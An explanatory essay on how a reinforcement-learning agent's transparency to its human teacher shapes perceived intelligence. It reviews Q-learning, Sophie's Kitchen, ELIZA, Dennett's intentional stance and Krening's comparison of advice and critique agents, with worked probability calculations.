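# How a learning agent's transparency to its human teacher affects how intelligent it seems

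## Teaching a learning agent and what it means for the agent to be transparent

A learning agent is a program or robot whose behaviour changes with experience and with what people tell or show it. In interactive machine learning, a person, the agent's teacher, gives it input while it is still learning and sees the results. The teacher often knows nothing about programming, and Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, stress that lay people should be able to teach easily and effectively. Transparency usually means how much the teacher can see of the agent's state, its reasons for acting and its use of her input. Researchers have asked whether more transparency makes an agent seem more intelligent to its teacher. Whether it helps her judge the agent more accurately is a separate question.

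Suppose an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to find the exit. A person watching on a screen says "right", but the agent moves up. The speech recogniser may have failed to recognise the word. The program may have registered the advice but moved at random anyway, as many learning programs do on a fixed share of their turns. Or it may have stored the advice to use the next time the agent reaches that square. The teacher can't tell from the screen which of these happened, but still has to decide what to say next.

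### How the agent learns

Many teachable agents use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The state is the agent's situation, here the square it occupies, and the actions are the four moves. The reward is a number the agent receives after each move, and the policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state. An agent with no good policy yet has to explore, which means trying moves whose results it cannot predict.

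Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, simulated a cleaning robot on a grid like this one. Reaching the exit earned 1 point, cleaning a patch of dirt earned half a point and breaking a vase cost 1. Their agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After every move the program corrects the estimate:

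$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new square. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and what the move turned out to be worth.

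With the values from that simulation, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, and every estimate starting at zero, the agent's first arrival at the exit raises the estimate for its last move from 0 to 0.1 and changes no other estimate. On a later pass, the estimate for the move before that one rises by 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. The estimate for the move before that doesn't change until yet another pass. So an agent that has found the exit once has learned something, but it will still wander about the far side of the grid exactly as it did before.

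A teacher can easily misread a learning agent's exploration. Hilpert and colleagues analyzed 816 statements that observers made about learning robots in an earlier study and found that people tended to equate learning with visible success. Some took exploration for aimlessness or for proof that the robot was not learning. A teacher who makes either mistake may tell the agent to try something else just when its estimates are improving.

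### Forms of teaching

The word "right" is action advice, an instruction about what to do next. If the teacher had waited for the agent to move and then said "bad", she would have given a critique, a judgement on what it had just done. She could also give a demonstration by taking the controls and steering the agent to the exit herself. If she tells the agent that the blue thing on the third row is a vase, she is labelling an example. If she watches two complete routes and marks one as better, she is rating them, as people do when they compare a chatbot's answers to help train it.

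Advice and critique enter a reinforcement learner at different points. The learner normally picks an action, carries it out, receives a reward and updates its estimates. Critique fits this cycle without changing it, since the program can treat "good" as a positive reward and "bad" as a negative one. Advice has to arrive before the program picks an action, and the designer must decide what effect it has. It might override the program's choice or only make the advised action more likely, and it might apply once or every time the agent returns to the same square. A teacher who tells the agent to go right won't know which of these the designer chose unless someone tells her or she can infer it from the agent's behaviour.

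### What a teacher can see

The simplest addition a designer can make to help the teacher is a sign that the program has used her input, such as an arrow that lights up when "right" registers. Compliance, where the agent visibly does what she has just told it to do, can serve the same purpose without an extra display.

A designer can also show what the learner has learned so far and where its estimates are still uncertain. In a grid task in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), human teachers saw the learner's current map of rewards in colour throughout the session, beside a map of its most probable moves. A program can also give a reason for a particular choice, for instance that it moved up because a vase stood to the right.

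A teacher who has one of these kinds of information does not necessarily have the others. The lit arrow shows that the agent received the word, but not whether it will remember it. A coloured map shows the agent's current estimates, but a teacher would have to compare it with the map from a minute earlier to see what her advice had changed. The reason about the vase explains one move and may have nothing to do with what the agent has learned.

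The signal that Hilpert and colleagues propose, which they call Insight, is a good test of these distinctions. It is the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last few moves:

$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_{t-i}|$$

where δ is the error from the square brackets above and N was 5 in their grid. Taking the absolute value means that a pleasant surprise and a nasty one count equally. A teacher who saw the signal jump while the agent blundered about would know that its estimates were changing. She would not know what it had learned, or whether her own words had anything to do with it. The published evaluation is a simulation, five runs of 300 attempts each, so it can show that the signal follows the learning process but not that a teacher would read it correctly.

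### The teaching loop

The idea that a learner should produce signals for its teacher's benefit can be traced fairly definitely to the MIT Media Lab. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005), Thomaz and Breazeal complained that researchers had put much more effort into algorithms that perform well on their own than into how well the human and the machine perform together. They made transparency part of their approach and defined it as the ways a learner can communicate the state of its internal process.

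In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) illustrated the point with a diagram. In the traditional picture, a learning program takes in examples and produces an output. Her version adds a channel back to the person, which she labelled "transparency". The learner's output then has to improve the person's next instruction as well as do the task. She argued that a "black box" does nothing for the quality of the teaching.

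Thomaz based her model on how adults teach children. A good instructor keeps a working idea of what the pupil has understood, and updates it partly by watching whether the pupil looks puzzled or attentive. The comparison is limited because a robot, unlike a child, frowns only if a programmer has linked the frown to some variable, so the frown is only as informative as that link.

The teacher's mental model of the agent is her working idea of what it knows, wants and will do. Suppose that on the grid she advises "right" and the agent moves up. She concludes that it does not understand directions, so she stops giving advice and starts saying "bad" whenever it strays from the route she has in mind. Each "bad" lowers the agent's estimate for a move, even though some of those moves are sound. The agent begins to avoid a useful part of the grid, and she takes this as further evidence that it is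 slow to learn.

In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, eighteen people played Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which they trained a character to bake a cake by using the mouse to send it rewards between −1 and 1. Players could also click on an object, such as the bowl, to make a reward about that object, but the program ignored the object and treated every reward alike. Many players tried the object rewards early on and later stopped using them, and several reported that these "did not seem to be working". They had correctly inferred this from the character's behaviour alone.

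By contrast, the ratio of ordinary rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving feedback. Many players said they gave more rewards once they had concluded that the rewards were helping. The study was small and had no comparison group, and its explanation for the change rests on interviews, but it is decent evidence that teachers adjust to what they see. Testing whether a deliberate signal makes them teach better required a controlled comparison, which Thomaz later made by having the character look at the objects it might use next.

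### Why a teacher is not an ordinary user

A driver who misjudges a satnav takes a wrong turn, and the satnav is the same device afterwards. A teacher's misjudgement changes the agent.

In the kitchen game, fifteen of the eighteen players at some point rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No correct step in the recipe leaves them there, so the researchers read these rewards as guidance, a way of saying "pick this up next". The program counted them in its estimates as praise for whatever the character had just done, which strengthened moves that nobody had intended to praise. Thomaz and Breazeal responded by adding a separate channel for guidance, which influences the choice of the next action.

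Gaps in what a teacher notices get into the training as well. In a 2009 experiment Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, asked 14 people to help a small robot called Junior learn what it could do with five objects by poking and grasping them. Of these teachers, 29% never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over, and they gave no examples of it. A robot that depended on one of those sessions would have had nothing from which to learn about tipping. (The same teachers were better than a systematic sweep at producing rare events, such as the lid coming off a box, so human selection has its advantages.)

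A learner with a built-in model of its teacher depends more on how that teacher behaves. The learner in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* assumes its teacher selects inputs to help it, and so learns more from each one. When the researchers substituted a teacher that chose at random, this learner lost its advantage over a simpler one and its results varied much more. Real teachers fall somewhere between ideally helpful and random. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes a well-known weakness of the field: untrained people teach in ways far from what reinforcement learning assumes.

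Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure the mismatch between what a teacher intends to teach and what a robot learns. Teachers typed what they meant to teach a puzzle-solving robot, and a language model matched the text to a list of concepts. The mismatch score for a round is 1 minus the share of the robot's newly learned concepts that the teacher had intended. A score of 0 means the robot learned only intended concepts, and a round in which it learned nothing scores 1.

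The printed formula for the score doesn't match one of the worked examples, in which the teacher wants to convey different shapes and different colours but the robot learns only the colours. Richter and colleagues score this 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because it ignores anything the teacher intended that the robot missed. A teacher needs to know both what the agent failed to learn and what it learned that she didn't intend. On the grid, for example, the agent might not have learned the way to the exit, or it might have learned to avoid a harmless square.

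The loop also makes it hard for researchers to tell what an active teacher understood from watching the robot, because her expectations alter her feedback and her feedback alters the robot. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) describes a "reactive mask" over the teacher's own intuitive logic. One remedy is to study observers, who watch an agent but cannot influence it. This isolates what people infer from behaviour, but it removes the consequences that make a teacher's inferences matter.

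### Ratings and what they are ratings of

"Transparency" can mean two things, which need separate names. Designed transparency is what the designer lets the teacher see, such as a lit arrow or a coloured map. Rated transparency is the score a teacher gives, usually on a questionnaire, for how clear the agent's behaviour or its use of her input was. A map of the agent's estimates can baffle a newcomer, who then rates the agent as obscure. An agent with no display may still get a high score because it always turns right when the teacher says "right".

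That obedient agent may also seem intelligent to her. Perceived intelligence is how intelligent a person judges the agent to be. Actual competence is how well the agent performs on a stated objective measure, such as the share of attempts in which it reaches the exit unaided. Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result on that measure, because a program can follow every instruction without storing any of them.

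People's judgements can still be informative. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), 34 observers estimated, in percent, how far two simulated robots had learned their tasks. They rated one robot as ahead early on and the other as ahead later, which matched the order of the robots' actual rewards. But the 816 statements also came from this study, and they include flat denials that a robot had learned anything. A group's average can track an agent's actual progress even when some members are badly wrong, but an agent usually has only one teacher.

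A higher rating of an agent's intelligence is easily confused with a more accurate one. Suppose one agent reaches the exit in nine attempts out of ten and another in three. If a lit arrow adds a point to the perceived intelligence of both, the agents seem more intelligent, but the teacher is no better at telling them apart. If a map of the agents' estimates lowers only the poor agent's rating, the average rating falls, but the teacher's judgement improves. In an experiment that reported only average ratings, the arrow would look more successful than the map.

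Trust raises the same problem. A teacher who trusts the agent is willing to rely on it, for example by leaving it alone on the grid. Calibrated trust matches the agent's actual reliability, so a teacher who has it leaves the first agent alone and stays with the second. A teacher with too much trust ends the lessons early, and one with too little keeps correcting an agent that no longer needs it. Players of Sophie's Kitchen decided for themselves when the character had learned enough. The experimenter then ran the character without them and paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it finished.

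## Why seeing a learner's response could make it seem more or less intelligent

Seeing more of a learning agent's response might make a teacher think the agent is more intelligent or less. An agent that visibly follows an instruction may seem to have understood it, and one whose moves she can predict may seem to be pursuing a goal. But the agent may stop seeming clever if she finds out exactly how the program works. If it shows doubt, she may conclude that it knows its own limits, or just that it knows very little. She may also rate it highly on everything because the lesson went well. More than one of these effects can occur in the same session, so a difference in average ratings rarely shows which one caused it.

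### Responses that follow an instruction

A response is contingent when it depends on what the person has just done. If the agent turns right within a second of the teacher saying "right", the teacher has evidence that it received the word and connected it with a direction. The more reliably and promptly the agent responds in this way, the more intelligent it should seem.

*Perceived Intelligence in Human–Robot Interaction* (Tusseyeva, Sandygulova and Rubagotti, 2024) reviews 25 studies. The one closest to this prediction is a game of "hot and cold" that Koay and colleagues ran in 2009. Each participant chose an object in a room and guided a robot towards it by calling "hot" or "cold". In the first and third rounds, the robot changed direction when it heard "cold". In the second, it ignored the words and moved at random, and participants rated it least intelligent in that round.

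This support is weaker than it looks, because everyone played the rounds in the same order. The third round scored higher than the first although the robot behaved the same way in both, probably because the bad round in between made the third seem better by comparison. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Participants rated how intelligently the robot responded to their directions, which is close to asking whether it responded at all.

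In *Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions* (Jensen, 2018), twenty-eight people taught a small humanoid robot to build English sentences out of Lego blocks with words printed on them. In one group the robot looked where the person looked, in another it nodded in response to what the person said and did, and in the third it looked around at random. People rated the gaze-following robot about one point friendlier than the randomly gazing one on a seven-point scale, but ratings of the robot's intelligence did not differ significantly.

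With so few people in each group, Jensen could easily have missed a real difference. In every group, a hidden operator also made sure the robot read a word aloud whenever the person held up a block. Every participant therefore had a robot that responded to the lesson itself, and following their gaze may have added little. If so, it matters what the robot responds to. Teachers may judge its intelligence by whether it responds to their instruction, and see its response to their gaze as merely polite.

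Contingency did change how people taught. Those with the gaze-following robot explained more of the grammar, while the others tended to wait for their robot to read each block and then praise the robot. *Effects of different kinds of robot feedback* (Fischer, Lohan and colleagues, 2013) also found that tutors adjusted to a robot when it responded to their social behaviour, but not when it tracked the objects they were presenting. A contingent response can evidently change how people teach without changing how intelligent they say the learner is.

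### How much a few moves are worth as evidence

What a teacher can conclude from one obedient move depends on how likely the agent was to make that move anyway. A small calculation with invented probabilities illustrates this.

The teacher is choosing between two ideas: the agent uses her input, or it moves at random among four directions. She starts with even odds. An agent that uses her input obeys "right" with probability 0.9, which allows for the occasional misheard word, and a random one goes right with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of these two numbers, the likelihood ratio:

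$$\frac{P(\text{uses input}\mid\text{obeys})}{P(\text{random}\mid\text{obeys})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.25} = 3.6$$

Three obedient moves raise the teacher's odds that the agent is using her input, rather than moving at random, to 3.6³, or about 47 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. A refusal has probability 0.1 if the agent uses her input and 0.75 if it moves at random, so one refusal divides the odds by 7.5 and lowers her probability to 0.86.

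When the teacher gives critique, such as saying "bad" after the agent moves up, she can see no effect until the agent returns to the same square. An agent that uses critique then does something other than move up with probability 0.95, and a random agent does so with probability 0.75. The teacher is therefore only 1.27 times as likely to see this behavior from an agent that uses critique as from a random one.

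| What the teacher has seen | Probability that the agent uses advice | Probability that the agent uses critique |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One move consistent with her input | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Three, then one that goes against it | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The agent would have to return to criticised squares about sixteen times without repeating its mistake to provide as much evidence in its favour as three obedient moves. But a repeated mistake is fairly strong evidence against the agent, because it divides the odds by five. A teacher who gives critique could therefore end a session thinking that the agent ignored her, even if it used all of her critique.

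How the agent's response changes the teacher's opinion also depends on what other explanation she is considering. An agent that ignores her but already knows the way to the exit will usually appear to follow good advice, because it was going that way anyway. If she thinks she might have such an agent, seeing it follow good advice shouldn't change her estimate of whether it is listening. She would have to recommend a detour to find out.

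The calculation covers only whether the learner uses the teacher's input. For that to make the learner seem intelligent, the teacher must also believe that intelligent agents use what people tell them. That belief is reasonable about pupils, but a remote-controlled car responds to every command without learning anything, so using input is not always a sign of intelligence.

### Behaviour the teacher can predict

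*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The physical stance uses the state of the machine and the laws of nature, and the design stance uses the instructions in its program. Both were already hopeless against the best chess programs, so an opponent does better to adopt the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and working out the most rational move given the information it has. Dennett regarded this as a practical choice that does not commit anyone to the view that the computer really has beliefs.

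If a teacher knows that the agent loses points for breaking a vase, she can interpret a detour on the grid as a way to avoid one. Otherwise, she may think the agent is dithering. Telling her about the agent's goals, or showing her what it has discovered so far, should therefore make the agent seem more intelligent without changing its behaviour.

Dennett also noticed that when such a prediction fails, people presume rationality so strongly that they first suspect missing information. They assume the person didn't hear or doesn't know English, and only later question whether he is rational. A teacher whose agent moves up after she says "right" may likewise blame the microphone, so an early refusal may lower the agent's perceived intelligence less than the calculation implies. A lit arrow would rule out that explanation. Disobedience should therefore look less intelligent with the arrow than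 without it, so a display that most designers would consider helpful could lower the agent's rating.

Predictability can also make an agent seem less intelligent. In Dennett's account, the intentional stance (predicting behavior from beliefs and goals) is useful when the design stance (predicting it from how the thing is designed to work) is impractical. A typewriter doesn't seem clever for ringing its bell near the margin, because anyone can predict that from its design. An agent that always moves right when told "right" soon becomes predictable in the same way. A teacher should be more impressed by moves she can predict only by thinking about what the agent is trying to achieve. She can't predict exploratory moves this way, because random steps aren't chosen as the best way to reach a goal.

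There is only indirect evidence that understanding raises ratings. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that better understanding is one reason people sometimes rate a robot as more intelligent after several sessions. In their experiment, people worked beside a robot arm for four sessions of four minutes each, and the intelligence rating rose significantly between the first session and the second. But nine of the twelve studies they reviewed on repeated sessions found no significant change. Where ratings did rise, the cause may have been better understanding or just that people had relaxed.

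### When someone explains the program

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic case that understanding a program lowers one's opinion of it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) presented a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could take whatever came between "you" and "me", whether "hate" or any other verb, and insert it into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

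Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and now sees the program as a curio rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum said he wanted his paper to change how readers saw his program ELIZA in just this way.

The same could happen to the agent on the grid. Its teacher might be impressed by how it has learned to avoid the vases, then discover that the program only adjusts numbers in a table. ELIZA was an extreme case, though, because it gave a strong impression of understanding with very little machinery and discarded almost everything people typed. How far a rating falls should depend on the gap between what the teacher had imagined and what she finds. A teacher who had mistaken exploration for aimlessness might even think better of the agent on learning that its estimates improve as it wanders.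 An explanation she couldn't follow, however, would not change her impression.

Weizenbaum offered this as an observation about people and did not test it, although researchers have since shown people the workings of robots and measured the effect. His best-known anecdote points the other way, though not conclusively. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his recollection that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew it was merely a program. According to the Open University's short history of AI, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA. She may have wanted privacy without thinking the program intelligent, and watching a man write a program is not the same as understanding it.

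Weizenbaum described how the illusion survives and then fails. The speaker credits her partner with background knowledge and insight that she has supplied herself. An odd reply may even improve the partner's image, because she finds a deeper meaning in it. Eventually her excuses for the partner become too massive or contradict one another, and the whole image may crumble. The calculation above divides the odds by 7.5 for every refusal, but on Weizenbaum's account the first few refusals might not make the partner seem any less intelligent, while a later one might destroy almost all of the impression.

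Weizenbaum proposed degrading ELIZA's performance in controlled steps to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. The proposal fits the argument of *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that he built the program as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines rather than to invent the chatbot.

### Signs of doubt

When ELIZA found no keyword in a user's sentence, one of its stock replies was "I am not sure I understand you fully". This was literally true, but a user could easily take it as a sign of careful listening, because it would be a tactful thing for a therapist to say.

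Weizenbaum admitted that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought a program that was to learn from people would have to reveal what it didn't understand, so that they would know what information to offer. That is a good reason for a learner to show doubt, but doing so could make it seem either more or less intelligent. If the agent stops at a junction and displays a question mark, the teacher may be pleased that it recognizes the gap in its knowledge, but she may also think that a more intelligent agent would not have needed to ask.

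Whether the agent's signal makes it seem more or less intelligent may depend on common ground, which is roughly what two partners can each assume the other knows. Jensen takes this concept from Herbert Clark's work on language. A question about a vase is sensible if the teacher has never mentioned vases, but if she has already explained them twice, it suggests that the agent forgot or wasn't listening. The signal should therefore raise the agent's intelligence rating early in the lesson and lower it later.

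In one of Jensen's experiments, a small robot talked people through building a Lego figure. At the end, one version recalled whether they had said they liked playing with Lego, and also commented on the weather. People perceived this version as more aware, more social and more interactive than one that did neither. These are not ratings of intelligence, but the result suggests that people notice when a robot remembers what they told it. Jensen also warns that such displays can lead people to overestimate what a robot can do.

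The agent's behavior after the teacher answers may matter more than the question mark itself. For Weizenbaum, the crucial test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what he was told, not just keep up a conversation. An agent passes a modest version of this test if it hears about one vase and stops asking about the others. If it asks again at every vase, its doubt will start to look like ignorance.

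### A lesson that went well

A halo effect occurs when a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. A teacher who enjoyed the session, or whose agent eventually reached the exit, may rate the agent higher on every quality, including intelligence. In that case, transparency might raise the intelligence rating only because it made the session less frustrating.

Godspeed, the most widely used questionnaire in this field, has separate scales for how intelligent, likeable, humanlike and lifelike a robot seems. Tusseyeva and colleagues cite an analysis in which these ratings were so closely correlated that it was doubtful whether they measured distinct concepts. A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would a set of robots in which the likeable ones really were more capable.

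Other findings fit a halo effect less well. In Jensen's sentence-building experiment, the robot's friendliness rose but its rated intelligence did not. The review also includes an experiment in which pairs of people made up stories with a robot that spoke either joyfully or neutrally. The robot's rated intelligence rose in both cases, but the increase was significant only for the neutral robot, whereas a halo effect should have favoured the joyful one. This is weak evidence, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the groups differed.

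People's success at a task may affect their ratings of an agent more than its charm does. In another experiment by Jensen, a mobile robot sent people round an office to collect various items. It gave some of them extra directions as they searched, such as "more to the right". These people performed better, but those who still did badly gave the robot lower ratings, apparently because they held it responsible. A responsive agent may get more of both the credit for success and the blame for failure.

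### Observations that would separate the explanations

An agent that uses advice well also tends to reach the exit sooner, so responsiveness to the teacher and a successful session usually occur together. An experimenter could separate them by having every agent reach the exit equally often and varying only whether its moves follow the teacher's words. If a halo effect from success fully explained the intelligence ratings, they would then be equal. The experimenter could also keep the agent's behavior the same and improve the session in an irrelevant way, such as by giving the teacher a surprise bonus. A halo effect should then raise the ratings for intelligence, friendliness and fun.

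Contingency matters only to observers who know what the instruction was. Someone who watches a recording without the teacher's voice has no reason to rate an obedient agent as more intelligent than one that takes the same route by itself. Predictability could still affect this person's rating, because an observer who knows the goal can work out where the agent should go without hearing the instructions. Researchers could test this by stopping the recording and asking observers to guess the next move. If predictability makes the agent seem intelligent, the people who guess best should also give the highest ratings, but only where guessing well requires them to think about the agent's goal.

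Testing an agent that responds with a delay would also help test these explanations. The agent could store each piece of advice and act on it the next time it reaches the same square. If teachers look for an immediate response, they should rate this agent as less intelligent. If their ratings recover once the experimenter explains the delay, the teachers had lacked a correct mental model of the agent.

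To test how teachers interpret doubt, an experimenter could have two agents show the same number of question marks, one when its estimates are uncertain and the other at random. If teachers see doubt as ignorance, both agents should seem less intelligent for showing it. If they see it as self-knowledge, the first agent should seem more intelligent than the second, provided teachers get enough chances to notice that its doubts are justified.

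A test of Weizenbaum's claim would have people rate the program's intelligence immediately before and after an explanation, without seeing any new behaviour in between. They would also take a short quiz on how the program works. If the claim is right, ratings should fall most among people who pass the quiz and had thought the program more sophisticated than it is.

All these comparisons would be more useful with two agents of known and unequal competence. A halo effect from a bonus should raise both agents' ratings equally. Well-timed doubt should instead widen the gap between the ratings, because the weaker agent would have to show doubt more often.

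## The experiment comparing advice with critique

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) reports an experiment in which the same people trained one agent with advice and another with critique. Krening and Feigh (2019) published the statistical tests in a conference paper of the same name. The teachers rated the advice agent as both more transparent and more intelligent, which suggests a possible link between the two, but the agents also differed in ways other than transparency.

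The 24 teachers were between 18 and 62 years old, and none was an expert in machine learning. They included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each taught both agents to play Radiation World, a computer game on a small grid. After a radiation leak, the agent has to find an injured person who can't move and take him to the exit while avoiding the radiation. The map never changes and the teacher sees all of it, so she usually knows the best route before the lesson starts.

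Teachers spoke to both agents. They could say only "up", "down", "left" or "right" to the advice agent, but they could say whatever they liked to the critique agent, such as "That's great" or "You're wasting time". A language program then classified each critique as positive or negative. In their slides on the same work, *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening add that they balanced the order of the two agents and let people practise first.

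Each lesson lasted until the agent did what the teacher wanted or she no longer wanted to continue. She then rated the agent from 0 to 10 for intelligence, performance, transparency, frustration and immediacy, meaning how promptly it responded. A transparency score of 10 meant that it was clear how the agent used her feedback. The slides define transparency more broadly, as how well teachers felt they understood what the agent was doing. For example, a teacher could see that the agent obeyed "right" without understanding why it wandered off afterwards.

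### An agent that treats advice as a push

Krening compares advice to a gentle push. The agent moves at once in the direction the teacher names and keeps going for a while. Then "friction" brings the push to an end, and the agent goes back to choosing its own moves. The designer sets the friction by deciding how many steps, S, a piece of advice should last:

$$S = \Delta t \times U$$

Here Δt is how many seconds the agent should follow the advice, and U is how many steps it takes per second. An agent that takes two steps a second and should obey for 2.5 seconds gets S = 5, a value Krening used in her simulations. She recommends starting with two to eight seconds. She advises against anything under half a second, because the teacher might not notice that the agent obeyed.

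The agent also remembers advice. It stores "right" for the square where it heard the word, and for any other square without advice that it crosses during the push. Whenever it comes back to one of these squares, it makes the stored move and ignores its own estimates. The agent could explore more if it followed stored advice only some of the time, but Krening decided against this because she had found that people became more frustrated with an agent that seemed to disregard them.

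New advice replaces old advice, so a teacher can correct her mistakes, but in the published procedure this happens only for the square the agent is in when she speaks. Suppose she once taught the agent to go down from a certain square, and now says "right" when the agent is two squares to the left of it. This time the agent keeps moving right through that square, but it also keeps the old advice and will go down from there on its next attempt. So even an agent designed to be intuitive can surprise its teacher.

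### An agent that weighs critique

The critique agent used Policy Shaping, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had developed with simulated teachers. The program treats "good" and "bad" as labels on the action the agent has just taken, rather than as extra reward. For each action in each state, it subtracts the number of "bad" labels from the number of "good" ones to get a balance, Δ. It then works out the probability that the action is right:

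$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

C is the chance that a label is correct. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the teacher has said. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) sets C at 0.7. With that value, if a teacher has called a move good three times and bad once, the balance is 2 and the probability that the move is right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84.

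The program multiplies this probability by the agent's own estimate of the chance that the move is best. It then rescales the results for all the moves so that they add up to 1. The table shows how this affects the move "up" early in training, when the agent has no preference among the four directions. The figures assume that C is 0.7 and that the teacher has not commented on any other move from that square.

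| What the teacher has said about "up" | Probability that "up" is right | Chance that the agent goes up next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 25% |
| "Bad" once | 0.30 | 17% |
| "Bad" twice | 0.16 | 9% |
| "Good" once | 0.70 | 32% |
| "Good" twice | 0.84 | 36% |

A teacher who says "bad" once can therefore expect the agent to repeat the mistake about one time in six when it returns to that state. If she praises a move twice, the agent will still choose a different one nearly two times in three. The earlier calculation of how much evidence a few moves provide assumed that an agent using critique would avoid a criticised move 95% of the time. This agent avoids it 83% of the time, so its teacher is even less likely to notice that her critique had an effect. In another version from Griffith and colleagues, which assumes that only one move in each state is right, a single "bad" cuts the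 chance of a repeat to one in eight, but the effect is still hard to notice in a short lesson.

Both agents use Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each estimate to track its uncertainty. To find the chance that each move is best, the program draws many values from these distributions and counts how often each move has the highest one. Without input from the teacher, the two agents would learn equally well. The advice agent ignores its estimates in every square her advice covers, while the critique agent still weighs its estimates against her critique.

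### Trials with simulated teachers

Krening first tested the agents with simulated teachers, which are programs that supply input from a prepared list. With S = 5, two pieces of advice, "down" and then "right", were enough to finish the game. The agent completed the task in 10 steps and earned a reward of 102 on every attempt, including the first. With four pieces of advice, it took a 12-step route that avoided the radiation and earned a reward of 100. These results show how little a teacher needs to say, but they don't measure the agent's ability to learn. Each piece of advice moved the agent five steps, so two covered the entire shorter route and the agent never had to choose a move.

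In another trial, the advice agent learned faster with advice on 20% of its steps than the critique agent did with critique on 98%. Krening calls the two kinds of input equivalent because the simulated critic used the same list of moves, approving the listed move in each square and condemning the other three. But each piece of advice identifies one move in four, which is 2 bits of information, while a verdict on a randomly chosen move provides only about 0.8 bits on average.

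The simulated critic may also have been a worse teacher than a person would be. Cederborg and colleagues had built a similar one for the game Pac-Man, and it gave negative feedback on any move that differed from its own winning strategy, even if the move would also have won. Agents trained on critique from 26 volunteers did better than those trained by the simulated critic, averaging 462 points against 444 on one board and 413 against 372 on another. The volunteers judged recorded games and never saw a learner respond to their critique, so people can evidently give useful critique without seeing a response, at least in a simple game.

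Krening used a simulated teacher to test friction, the setting that controls how long an agent follows each piece of advice. When the teacher gave advice on 20% of steps, an agent that followed each piece for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step, but worse later on. The five-step agent had stored some advice for squares beside a wall and kept walking into the wall. A person would have noticed and given new advice, but the simulated teacher often stayed silent. Krening argues that if she hadn't understood this, she might have rejected a setting that suits human teachers well.

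### How people rated the two agents

The human teachers favoured the advice agent on all five ratings. Krening and Feigh show the averages only in a chart and give no t statistics, but the approximate size of each difference can be estimated from their p-values. The sizes in this table assume two-sided tests on all 24 pairs of scores. Each is the average difference between a teacher's ratings of the two agents, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across teachers.

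| Rating | Result for the advice agent | p-value | Approximate size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | More immediate | 0.000002 | 1.3 |
| Transparency | Clearer | 0.00001 | 1.1 |
| Intelligence | More intelligent | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Frustration | Less frustrating | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Performance | Better | 0.035 | 0.5 |

These are large differences for a study of this size, and because every teacher rated both agents, they can't be explained by some teachers rating more strictly than others. Only the result for performance is shaky, because it would not be significant at a threshold of 0.01, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the number of ratings.

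The advice agent also did better by objective measures. It earned more reward, finished each attempt in fewer steps and took less time to train. The number of instructions did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), and Krening and Feigh conclude that the two agents demanded equal effort. This result doesn't establish equal effort, because a study of 24 people could easily miss a real difference, and a teacher may find it harder to judge a move than to say "left".

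The advice and critique agents differed most in their ratings for promptness and clarity. The difference in perceived performance was about half the difference in perceived intelligence. If teachers had thought the advice agent intelligent mainly because it did well, the difference in perceived performance should have been at least as large as the difference in perceived intelligence. These results fit the idea that teachers look for a response to their instructions better than they fit a halo effect from success.

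This evidence is weak, though. Krening and Feigh did not test whether the agents differed more on one rating than another, and a small gap in perceived performance could mean that teachers found performance harder to score. Teachers also decided when to stop, so many may have continued until the critique agent was nearly as good as the advice agent. The two agents would then have performed similarly by the end, even though teaching them had been very different.

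### Why the experiment cannot credit transparency

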